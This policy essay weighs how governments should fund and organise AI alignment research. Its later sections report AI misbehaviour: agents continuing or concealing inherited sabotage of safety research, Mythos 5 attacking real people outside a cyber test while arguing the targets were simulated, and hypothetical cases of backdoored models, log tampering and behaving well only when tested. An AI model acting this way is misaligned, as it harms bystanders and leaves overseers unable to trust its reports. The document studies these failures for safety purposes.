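If such a method cost £3 million to develop and saved each of five developers £1 million in failed products and repairs, they would gain £5 million together, so the research would be worth doing. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose £2 million while its four rivals each gained £1 million, so all five would have a reason to wait for another to pay. The method might also prevent £20 million of harm to people who are neither developers nor customers. This would make the research far more valuable, but it would give the developers no more reason to pay for it unless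 the law made them liable for the harm.

A developer could keep an alignment method secret and sell a better product. Its rivals' models would then be no safer, and outsiders could not check whether the method worked.

The argument is weaker for research that quickly improves a product. Customers want models that follow instructions, and companies developed training on human feedback without waiting for government funding. Underinvestment is more likely when the benefits are distant or go mostly to other people, as with theories about systems that nobody has built.

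OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, says that no single organisation can make sure advanced AI is safe for everyone. OpenAI thinks AI developers are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. But it said outside teams could pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", according to Business Today (2026).

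Philanthropists were already paying for some of this work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy is the largest philanthropic funder in the field and also Transformer's main funder. Schmidt Sciences had given more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects. The British fund's first £15 million, about $20 million, was therefore a large addition to a small field.

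Governments can also wait for each other to pay for alignment research. A proof funded by British taxpayers would be just as useful to a developer in California, and most of the leading developers are American. An international fund reduces this problem by sharing the cost. Andy Burnham wants the G20 to reach a deal in 2027 on keeping AI beneficial, according to The Straits Times, and such a deal could spread the cost more widely.

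### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

Its public funders are the British, Canadian and Australian institutes, the research agency ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder of research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) also contributes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business take part as well. The other members are philanthropic funders and investors. They are Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

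Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get cloud computing, credits for using companies' models, and advice from the institute's alignment team throughout a project, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Private investors in the coalition may put money into commercial alignment products.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes a two-stage selection process. Institute staff, called research sponsors, first reviewed short expressions of interest. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for about three weeks to improve the plan and budget. A separate panel assessed the full applications so that sponsors would not judge proposals they had helped to write, and a selection board made the final decisions.

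The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60, in eight countries. It therefore funded at most 7.5 per cent of all applications, but 59 per cent of those it shortlisted.

The deadline for the first stage was 10 September, and applicants were due to hear back on 17 September, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. If the institute kept to that timetable, its staff assessed more than 100 applications a day. A fast first review can remove weak proposals with little work, but it may also remove good ones that seem unfamiliar, which is a particular risk for a fund that wants ideas from people new to alignment.

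If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. If the first 60 had shared only the original £15 million, the average would have been £250,000. In February the government described the £27 million as available, and by August the institute said on its website that it had already been awarded to "over 60 projects".

### Three of the funded projects

The institute chose three projects to show the range of the research. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where information on the web came from and how trustworthy it is. It might record "this drug is safe" as a manufacturer's claim rather than a fact. This could help a model separate fact from opinion and make it less likely to copy bad behaviour from what people write.

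Scientist AI also has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it judges claims without pursuing aims of its own. However, the words the components exchange may not reflect how either reached its conclusion. The project would need to show that they do before people could rely on them.

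The second project comes from economics. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues study how to design rules and control information so that people with different interests still produce a good result. Auction rules are a familiar example. The team is modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates.

They are also studying what an AI system should remember. Developers can make a system forget, which nobody can do to an employee or a bidder. For example, an overseer might question the same system about a suspicious piece of work in 50 separate sessions. If the system cannot remember its earlier answers, it may have more trouble keeping a false story consistent. But a system that forgets might repeat a mistake that someone has already corrected.

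Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Many different sets of weights can fit the same training data, and researchers struggle to predict which one an optimiser will reach. The model might behave as intended in new situations with some of these sets but not others.

The Stanford researchers are testing Energy Conserving Descent, a method Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. Its behaviour is meant to follow a known probability distribution, so researchers could estimate in advance how likely each type of solution is. They want to know whether this holds at a meaningful scale, and whether they can use it to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones. If the method works only on small models, developers will learn little from it about the systems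 they sell.

It is early to judge what the fund has achieved. The institute recommended that projects last six to 24 months, so those that began around the February announcement would finish between August 2026 and February 2028. Each must then submit a final report. In that time, the Stanford project could show fairly clearly whether a training method behaves as predicted on larger models. The value of the economists' theory will depend more on whether developers or governments later use it.

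### The second round

When the UK government announced the grants in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it promised a second round that summer. In March the AI Security Institute still expected applications to reopen that summer. By August it had changed the fund's website to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason there, but expected to run other academic grant programmes.

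The departures of May and June may have contributed, because the fund relied on the institute's alignment researchers for advice and several of them had just left for the non-profit Resolution. If each of the 101 shortlisted proposals took a sponsor one day a week for three weeks, the total was 303 working days, or about a fifth of the institute's technical staff working full time for those weeks. The institute may also have spent all the money in the first round, or changed its priorities.

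Lack of money is now less likely to be the obstacle. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It said the money was for testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention grants. The research could include alignment work outside the institute, but the announcement doesn't commit the institute to funding any.

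### Company money in a tester's fund

The UK institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies contribute to the fund it runs. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the money added by February. These contributions could affect which projects the fund supports and how the institute treats the companies when it tests their models.

OpenAI said its money would not create a new process for selecting projects "nor influence the existing process", Business Today reported. The institute's rules partly support this by requiring checks for conflicts of interest from the first stage. Applicants had also submitted their proposals months before OpenAI joined.

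However, the same rules allowed certain funders to apply their own scoring methods in addition to the five standard criteria. A company that was one of those funders could therefore have some influence without changing the existing process. OpenAI's assurance would be more convincing if the institute named the funders that used their own methods and published what they scored.

The fund's advisory board also has ties to AI companies and to a grantee. Zico Kolter, a member, was on OpenAI's board when the fund launched, according to Transformer. Sydney Levine, another member, works at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio is also a member, and LawZero, which he founded, received a grant. The board guides strategy and does not award grants, and few people know the field well without having worked in it. Still, because of these ties, the fund needs to record who withdrew from which decisions.

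The effect on testing is probably smaller. The £5.6 million goes to outside researchers, so the institute would not have to lay off any testers if OpenAI stopped contributing. Seven months after the grant, the institute published its findings about unauthorised attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is some evidence that the institute can still embarrass a donor, but one critical report can't show that the money has no influence, because outsiders would not know if the institute had softened or dropped others.

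The companies can also put more pressure on the institute through access than through grants, because it depends on their goodwill to see unreleased models. Refusing their money would leave that dependence in place, but it would remove one source of suspicion at little cost. The government could replace OpenAI's contribution with less than 5 per cent of the £120 million it announced in October.

Another option is a compulsory levy on all large AI developers. No company could then leave its rivals to pay, and none could withdraw its money after a bad test result. But a levy would need legislation, and developers based abroad might resist it. Voluntary contributions are quicker to arrange, which may be why the fund has relied on them.

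A recent case at ARIA, another of the fund's backers, shows how quickly such links can become a political problem. Its chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a job at Anthropic. Officials learned of this on 31 July 2026 and agreed in August that he could stay on as chair if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic, according to the science minister's letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026). The news became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

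Clifford resigned on 6 September but was to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. For that period, officials ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required fortnightly reports on how the safeguards were working. Clifford would have owed duties to both organisations at once, which is a more direct conflict than a donation to a shared fund. Still, recusal rules that officials considered adequate in August lasted less than a week after the job became public. The Alignment Project's rules might not reassure the public either if a funded project produced results unusually convenient for a donor.

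The British government is accepting much larger contributions elsewhere. HM Treasury announced in October that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new state laboratory for AI and biosecurity. The laboratory is separate from the UK institute, but ministers responsible for both will have another reason to stay on good terms with the two companies.

### Other grant programmes

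The UK institute had made grants before, first to 20 projects on how society could withstand AI-related failures in systems such as finance, healthcare and energy. It then opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025, mainly for research on security and misuse. Applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the grant, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. If assessors can enforce it, this condition keeps taxpayers from paying for work that companies would have done anyway.

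ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, worth £59 million, is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its teams work on category theory (a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together), formal verification (proving that a system meets a precise specification) and "sociotechnical integration" (how organisations and people would use such systems). In September 2026 ARIA listed the programme's funding as open, a month after the UK institute said it was unlikely to repeat its own fund that year.

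Canada supports the Alignment Project through both CIFAR and its own institute. A country can therefore fund alignment research through a body that does not test models, as Britain does with ARIA. This separates grant-making from testing, although the Clifford case shows that it does not remove conflicts of interest.

Companies also give grants directly. In August 2026 the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The table lists this programme with the others.

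| Programme | Who runs it | Money | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | UK institute | £27 million; £50,000 to £1 million a project | Alignment and control |
| Challenge Fund | UK institute | £50,000 to £200,000 a project | AI security and misuse |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | £59 million | Mathematical methods for safe AI, and their use |
| AI safety science programme | Schmidt Sciences | Over $10 million to 27 projects | AI safety |
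| Safety research grants | Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 a project, in credits | Safety of open-weight models |

The largest Thinking Machines grant is worth less than £40,000 at the exchange rate of the fund's launch, which is below the smallest grant from the Alignment Project. The grants are credits for Tinker, the company's own service, so they can support experiments on open-weight models but can't pay a mathematician's salary. Public grants can support research that needs people more than computers, including much of the theory that companies are least likely to fund.

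### Outside grants compared with in-house work

Grants are slow to start. Nearly seven months passed between the opening of the Alignment Project and the announcement of its awards. Even the Challenge Fund, designed to be faster, allowed eight to ten weeks between application and decision. The institute's own staff needed about three months to publish their study of why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. In-house researchers can change plans in a day when a new model behaves strangely, so they are better suited to urgent questions.

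However, a fund can start far more work at once. The UK institute spends £66 million a year and has about 100 technical staff, or roughly £660,000 for each. On that very crude basis, £27 million would pay for about 41 years of one researcher's work. If each of the 60 funded projects employed two people for 15 months, the same money would pay for 150 years. This comparison favours the grants because the institute's budget also covers computing, testing and administration, but grants would still look cheaper if only half of that budget went on technical staff.

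Outside funding also brings in people whom an institute would struggle to hire. Professors of economics at Yale and MIT are unlikely to become British officials, but they may spend part of their time on alignment if someone pays for it. Sixty teams are also less likely than one office to share a blind spot. The UK government quoted Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, as saying that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

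With that many teams, some may solve problems that don't fit together, as the UK institute's alignment team had warned. The fund tried to address this by publishing its research questions by discipline and giving each shortlisted applicant a sponsor. Both steps required in-house experts who understood how the problems were related, so funding research outside government depends on some of the knowledge that a smart buyer needs.

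Most alignment research benefits from openness, because when a method is published, anyone can use it and more people can look for its mistakes. The Alignment Project's rules also give the fund a free licence to use anything its grantees invent, with the right to license it to others, so it could pass a useful method to every developer. In-house work is more suitable for projects that use classified information about weapons or a developer's confidential training methods, which cannot easily go to a university that wants to publish. The Alignment Project's standard checks on applicants cover legal registration, finances and fraud, though it can require more.

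Some projects need more access to models than others. The fund's credits let researchers query commercial models but don't give them white-box access. Bergemann and Morris can do much of their theory without either kind of access. Silverstein and Ganguli need enough computing power to train models of a realistic size, but those models don't have to be OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A team studying why an unreleased model hides its errors would need the company's help, which an institute with an existing testing agreement is more likely to get.

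Grants protect research from some disruptions but not others. A two-year grant can continue after the officials who approved it have left, and one team's resignation will not end all 60 projects. But the agreements are with host organisations, so a researcher who changes university during a project loses the funding agreement. The fund also normally pays monthly in arrears, which a small non-profit may find harder to manage than a large university.

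The end of a grant is a greater difficulty. An economist who spends two years learning about alignment will probably go back to other subjects if there is no further funding to apply for. Universities are also reluctant to create permanent jobs in a field whose main public fund may open only once. Projects paid for directly by the UK institute were supposed to last four to six months, which is hardly long enough to recruit a researcher. A government that wants outsiders to build up the field would do better to promise a modest sum every year than to spend £27 million on a single round.

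## The case for doing only the alignment research that needs a state

If universities and non-profits can do most alignment research with public money, an institute's own researchers could do only the part that outsiders can't. Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI* distinguishes the benefits of being in government from those of being independent. He did not apply this distinction to the UK institute's alignment projects, but it could help identify that part by asking whether a project needs a state or only an independent organisation that companies and the public trust.

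A trusted outsider can sign confidentiality agreements, run experiments and publish criticism. Only a state can share its secrets, force a company to hand over evidence, change the law or make treaties. Five kinds of alignment research might need one of these powers:

- research that uses classified information about threats
- studies of alignment failures at several rival companies, which share their records in confidence
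- investigations of serious incidents, with legal powers
- shared technical practice, where competition law makes companies wary of agreeing among themselves
- methods for verifying agreements between states

### Classified threat information

Governments hold secret information about security threats, and CNAS (2025), an American security policy think tank, found that the private sector lacks national security expertise.

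Most of this information is about people who might misuse AI. For example, the head of MI5 has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Such intelligence helps an institute decide which requests a model must refuse, which is evaluation or safeguards research rather than alignment research.

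Alignment researchers would need secrets in fewer cases. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a hostile state has planted documents on the web that make any model trained on them write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The agency may refuse to tell a university the phrase, since that could expose its source. Researchers with security clearance could check whether a new model has the flaw and whether further training removes it.

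Even then, most of the science can be public. In October 2025 AISI published work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on planting such backdoors through training data, and found that this may be easier than people had believed. Researchers can openly develop a method for finding backdoors, and a few cleared staff can then apply it to the secret case.

There seems to be no public example from 2025 or 2026 of alignment research that relied on classified information. Governments would probably keep any example secret, so the lack of public ones is weak evidence that none exists. But the public evidence supports hiring a handful of alignment researchers with security clearances rather than building a large classified programme.

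### Failures at rival companies

Rare failures are hard for one company to understand. Suppose a company's AI agent sabotages its task in two of 100,000 runs. The company checks 200 features of those runs, such as the length of the task or the tools available, each of which occurs in a tenth of all runs. The two failures will share about two of these features by chance alone, so the company can learn almost nothing from a shared feature. If five companies pool their records of ten failures, a feature will almost never be common to all ten by chance, so any that is would be a good clue to the cause.

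A company may not want to show rivals these records, which could embarrass it or reveal how it trains its models. Companies could instead give the records to an institute that publishes only the common pattern.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. In September 2025 AISI wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, for work it did alongside the US center. In 2026 it attacked the internal monitors of several companies. But these projects concerned safeguards and control. When Järviniemi and colleagues compared alignment failures across developers, they ran the models themselves. No institute is known to have pooled companies' confidential records of alignment failures.

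Such a study needs a trusted outsider, but the outsider doesn't have to be a state body. A non-profit could sign the same confidentiality agreements, and some companies already let outside evaluators work among their staff. An institute has the advantage of not needing the companies' money, but companies may worry that an official body will pass what it learns to a regulator.

The case for state research is stronger when findings would be dangerous to publish. In *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023), Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that some alignment discoveries also make AI more capable. For instance, a method that keeps a model faithful to its instructions through a month-long task would also make it better at month-long cyberattacks. They suggested sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing risk, and thought national institutes might be well placed to run the exchange.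 ProMarket describes the nearest equivalent, a planned American centre for sharing information about AI security threats, but it would deal with attacks, not alignment research.

### Serious incidents

Legal powers matter most when a company has a reason not to cooperate. If a company's AI agent deleted a hospital's backups and then edited the log to hide it, researchers would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, its tools and the original log to find out why. If the model behaved like this once in 1,000 runs, they would have to repeat the task about 3,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again.

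The company might retrain the model within a week and delete the old version. If the new version behaved well, nobody outside the company could tell whether the retraining had removed the cause or taught the model to hide it better. Of the five candidates, this one most clearly needs a state, because a non-profit could ask the company to keep the old weights but only a body with legal powers could order it to.

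The UK institute has never used legal powers in such an investigation, because it has none. Its study of why Mythos 5 attacked real people is the closest British example, but the attack began in the institute's own test, so the institute did not have to force anyone to hand over the logs. It might not hear of an incident elsewhere, because companies do not have to report them. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the UK Parliament published a letter asking the government what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate.

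The EU's AI Office has enforcement powers, so it is better placed to try. A British investigator would have difficulty even with new powers, because most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

The institute also does not need to hold these powers itself. A separate investigator could order a company to preserve a model and then ask the institute's alignment researchers to examine it. This would let the institute keep the companies' cooperation, which its testing depends on, though companies might still become more guarded if they knew its staff also worked for the investigator.

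### Competition law

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals because rivals can use them to raise prices or to avoid improving their products. A company can decide on its own to delay a model, but if all the leading companies agree to delay, customers can't switch to one that would have moved faster.

Some cooperation on alignment is fairly safe legally, and some is risky. Suppose four developers discover that a common way of rewarding models teaches them to hide errors. They could share their findings, adopt the same test for hidden errors, or agree that none of them will release a model that fails the test. The last option would probably do the most for safety, but it restricts competition the most. American courts judge much cooperation case by case, by its effects on competition, so the companies may not know in advance which agreements are lawful.

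A lawsuit in September 2026 showed that the risk is real. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that four people who pay for chatbots sued the four companies in a federal court in California on 18 September. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. Six days before the suit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three had publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cited a July statement in which senior employees at several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

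The complaint is only indirect evidence that competition law holds back alignment work, because its claims are allegations and concern the pace of development, not the exchange of research. But it gives company lawyers a concrete reason for caution, because public statements about safety led to a proposed nationwide class action in less than a week. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter joint safety testing, information sharing and the pooling of resources, even where these are clearly beneficial.

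The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, so a public body could still help. If an institute develops a good test for hidden errors and each company decides separately whether to use it, the companies have less need to make agreements with each other. The UK institute's October 2026 proposal to develop technical best practice with industry is an example of this approach.

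The White House has also brought rivals together. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September, eleven days after the lawsuit, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed an accord with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. The accord shows that a government can get competitors to make the same public promises, but it is not alignment research.

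#### Permission or research?

A government's invitation does not make an agreement lawful, and a British institute cannot waive American law. Amodei wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", not to do research or even take part in the companies' discussions. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not have to wait for an exemption before starting work.

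Some members of Congress have tried to create an antitrust exemption. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in the U.S. House by Representative Latta of Ohio, would have let companies exchange information about AI security risks in good faith. It would also have covered some strategies for reducing those risks through delays, which is close to what the plaintiffs call illegal. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

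In July Senators Schiff and Banks put forward a separate bill. A summary from Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), points out that the law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats but gives no equivalent protection for AI threats. Its main example is model copying. Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which the labs could use to train their own. This is a good argument for cooperation on security, but little evidence that the law has stopped companies from sharing alignment research.

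A broad exemption looks politically difficult. Huamani's report quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, as saying "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the administration suspected the companies of trying to keep out competitors.

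Competition lawyers also see less need for an exemption than the companies do. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of experts opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

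Competition law is therefore a better reason for the state to coordinate than for it to do research. Only the state can issue the waiver or the guidance, but the technical work could come from an institute or from a private standards body that the companies do not control. An institute that did this work would need a few alignment researchers, because a common test for hidden errors is worse than no test if models can learn to pass it while still hiding errors.

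### Agreements between states

If states agree to limit dangerous AI development, each will want to know that the others are complying. No such agreement is in force, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to help secure a global convention on AI safety and security.

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will let an AI system do AI research until it has passed a test for sabotage. Inspectors must confirm that the system in use is the one that passed, without learning enough to copy it. Engineers could compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights do, and compare it before and after the test. They could run the test on a sealed computer that reports only the score.

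Fingerprints and sealed computers don't help if the model recognises the test and behaves well only during it. Developers can already produce this behaviour by accident, and a state that wanted to cheat might train a model to do it on purpose. Detecting this behaviour is alignment research, whereas those two measures are ordinary computer security.

University researchers could invent a detection method and test it on open-weight models. But only governments can negotiate access to a rival's data centres, and their intelligence agencies know most about how a rival might cheat. This research therefore needs a state once someone has to adapt a method to a real treaty.

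No institute is publicly known to be doing this work yet. The UK institute's blog, which goes back to February 2024, has no post on verifying international agreements. According to AISI, the international network of institutes finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. Common evaluation methods would be useful to treaty inspectors, but China is not a member, so the network could not agree on a verification method with the country that matters most to the Americans.

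### What the test leaves out

Most alignment theory needs neither secrets nor legal powers. Much of the UK team's theoretical programme now continues at the non-profit Resolution, which is fairly good evidence that it did not need a state. Much experimental work on open-weight models also needs neither secrets nor legal powers, so it does not need a state either.

A state may still want to fund this research. Guest and colleagues' criterion was whether the work mainly reduces the risk of accidents and misuse, and much alignment theory could meet it. A government can use that criterion to decide what to fund, and consider whether the work needs a state when deciding who should do it.

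Guest and colleagues also describe how successful alignment research could make things worse. Suppose a company would earn £100 million by releasing a model, but an accident would cost the company £200 million and everyone else £2 billion. If the chance of an accident is 80 per cent, the company's expected loss from an accident is £160 million, so it does not release the model. If researchers reduce the chance to 20 per cent, its expected loss falls to £40 million, so it releases the model. Everyone else's expected loss then rises from zero to £400 million.

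They suggest a regulator that can block releases whose risks society would not accept. A government that funds alignment research but lacks this power has neglected a job that no university or non-profit could do for it.

The test also has a practical weakness. Serious incidents and treaty negotiations come irregularly, and researchers who waited for them would lose their skills or leave. Like a smart buyer's staff, they would need ordinary research in between. An institute could allow this and still keep the test by asking staff to name the government task that a project prepares them for. For instance, recreating a known failure in an open-weight model would qualify as practice for the next incident.

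## Can testing be separated from alignment research?

All four positions are based on the assumption that people can tell testing from alignment research. The work is a series of steps, from giving a model an existing test to inventing a new way of training it, and the result of one step often leads to the question studied in the next. The UK institute (AISI) has worked on every step, and most of the examples in this table come from projects on its blog.

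| Work | Question | Example from the UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Running known tests | How capable is this model? | A joint test with the US center of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model |
| Building new tests | How can we measure something nobody measures well yet? | A test of whether AI agents can break out of the isolated systems they run in |
| Studying when tests mislead | Can we trust the score? | A comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging |
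| Testing for misaligned tendencies | Will the model misbehave when it has the chance? | Two rounds of tests for sabotage of safety research |
| Explaining misbehaviour | Why did the model do that? | The study of Mythos 5's attack on real people |
| Trying changes | Does anything make the model behave better? | A study of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear |
| Devising training methods and theory | How could developers build models that behave well? | The alignment team's work on debate |

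Supporters of an evaluation-only role would probably accept everything down to testing for misaligned tendencies, since all of that is measurement. They might disagree about whether the institute should try to explain misbehaviour, but they would oppose trying changes. Supporters of in-house research would want the institute to do all of this work, though an institute acting as a smart buyer might do only a little on new training methods. Supporters of outside funding could leave tests and explanations to the institute and pay universities and non-profits to work on new methods and theory.

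People who want an institute to do only the alignment research that requires a government would divide the work by who is able to do it, rather than by whether it counts as testing or alignment research. They might leave a university to explain why an open-weight model misbehaved, but ask the institute to do the same kind of work when the evidence is in a company's confidential records.

The UK institute's own labels don't clearly separate testing from alignment research. In March 2025 AISI listed three parts of alignment research: alignment methods, "alignment evaluations" and the automation of alignment work. It wanted ways to measure whether an alignment method works on tasks where people's judgements are unreliable. By that classification, an institute that only evaluates models can still be doing alignment research. The institute published its tests for sabotage as the work of its red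 team but filed the study of Mythos 5 under "Alignment". Four researchers, Souly, Kirk, D'Cruz and Davies, worked on all of these studies.

### Testing what a model will do

To test hacking ability, testers give a model good tools, ask it to break into something and count its successes. To test for misaligned tendencies, they give it chances to misbehave without asking it to, and count how often it does. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes the second kind of test as "a significantly harder scientific problem". If the model never misbehaves, it may be well behaved, it may not have noticed its chances, or it may be waiting for a better one.

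The institute published its first such tests in November 2025. Souly and colleagues used one AI model to simulate an AI company, including its staff and computer systems, and had the model being tested work there as a research assistant. Each task was to change, improve or monitor the behaviour of an AI model, so a tested model whose goals conflicted with the task's purpose could quietly do the work badly.

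The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the model under test was itself the one being changed, and whether it worked alone or with a user. The two Anthropic models that often refused to take part did so mainly because of the purpose, such as making models less autonomous or contributing directly to their own training. The researchers therefore learned something about the causes of a tendency from a test designed to measure it.

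An AI grader also checked the runs for sabotage and flagged some of them. People read a sample of the flagged runs and found that every one was a false alarm. An institute that published the grader's figures without checking them would have reported sabotage that never happened.

In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* described a larger version with 297 scenarios. The institute tested four Anthropic models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. None sabotaged the research spontaneously, and the two newest almost never refused to help.

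The researchers then added a harder test. They gave each model a partial record of work in which an earlier agent had begun to sabotage the task, and let the model carry on. A well-behaved model should point out the problem and correct it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did.

Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. The researchers examined cases where a model inherited a record containing reasoning about sabotage and continued the sabotage. In 65 per cent of Mythos Preview's cases, the model discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but presented the work as harmless, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute did not know the cause and called for further investigation.

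The right response depends on that cause. If Mythos Preview was only copying the style of the record, a company could largely solve the problem by checking the records passed between agents. If it tends to conceal misconduct in general, the company should not trust any monitor that reads only the model's reports. The study was all evaluation, since nobody in it tried to improve a model. But an official who wanted to act on the 65 per cent figure would also need to know what caused it.

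### An incident that the testers could not fully explain

The same gap appeared after the institute's own incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff tested seven models in 122 runs of a challenge on simulated computer networks. In ten runs, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the real internet against people and organisations unconnected to the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

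The institute first looked for causes in the test. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. The safety of the test therefore depended partly on a wrong assumption about alignment.

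These flaws did not explain every attack, because in some runs an agent attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Repeating the test would have produced another count of such runs, at some risk to the public. The institute also fixed the network controls, which would make the next test safer but would not show why the model had attacked outsiders or whether it might do so elsewhere.

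Järviniemi and colleagues tried to find out in their October study. When an AI agent works on a long task, it periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, or asked it directly about the target. Since the rest of the summary stayed the same, they could see what difference the added information made.

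The researchers ran the simulation 25 times with no additions, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack, or preparations for it, in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in three of 25 runs.

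They also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the target was real. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the target was an AI because the person's software project included a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued, circularly, that the exercise had to be solvable, that attacking this person was the only way left to solve it, and that the organisers must therefore have invented the person.

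The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", most likely to finish the task. All the invalid arguments they found supported the view that the target was simulated, which would let the model continue. If it had merely reasoned badly, some of its mistakes should have supported the view that the target was real. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer of these invalid arguments, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

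They suspect that Anthropic's training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it complete its work, whether or not the evidence supported that conclusion. Their evidence is indirect because they had no detailed information about the training, and they recommended that researchers who have that information investigate further.

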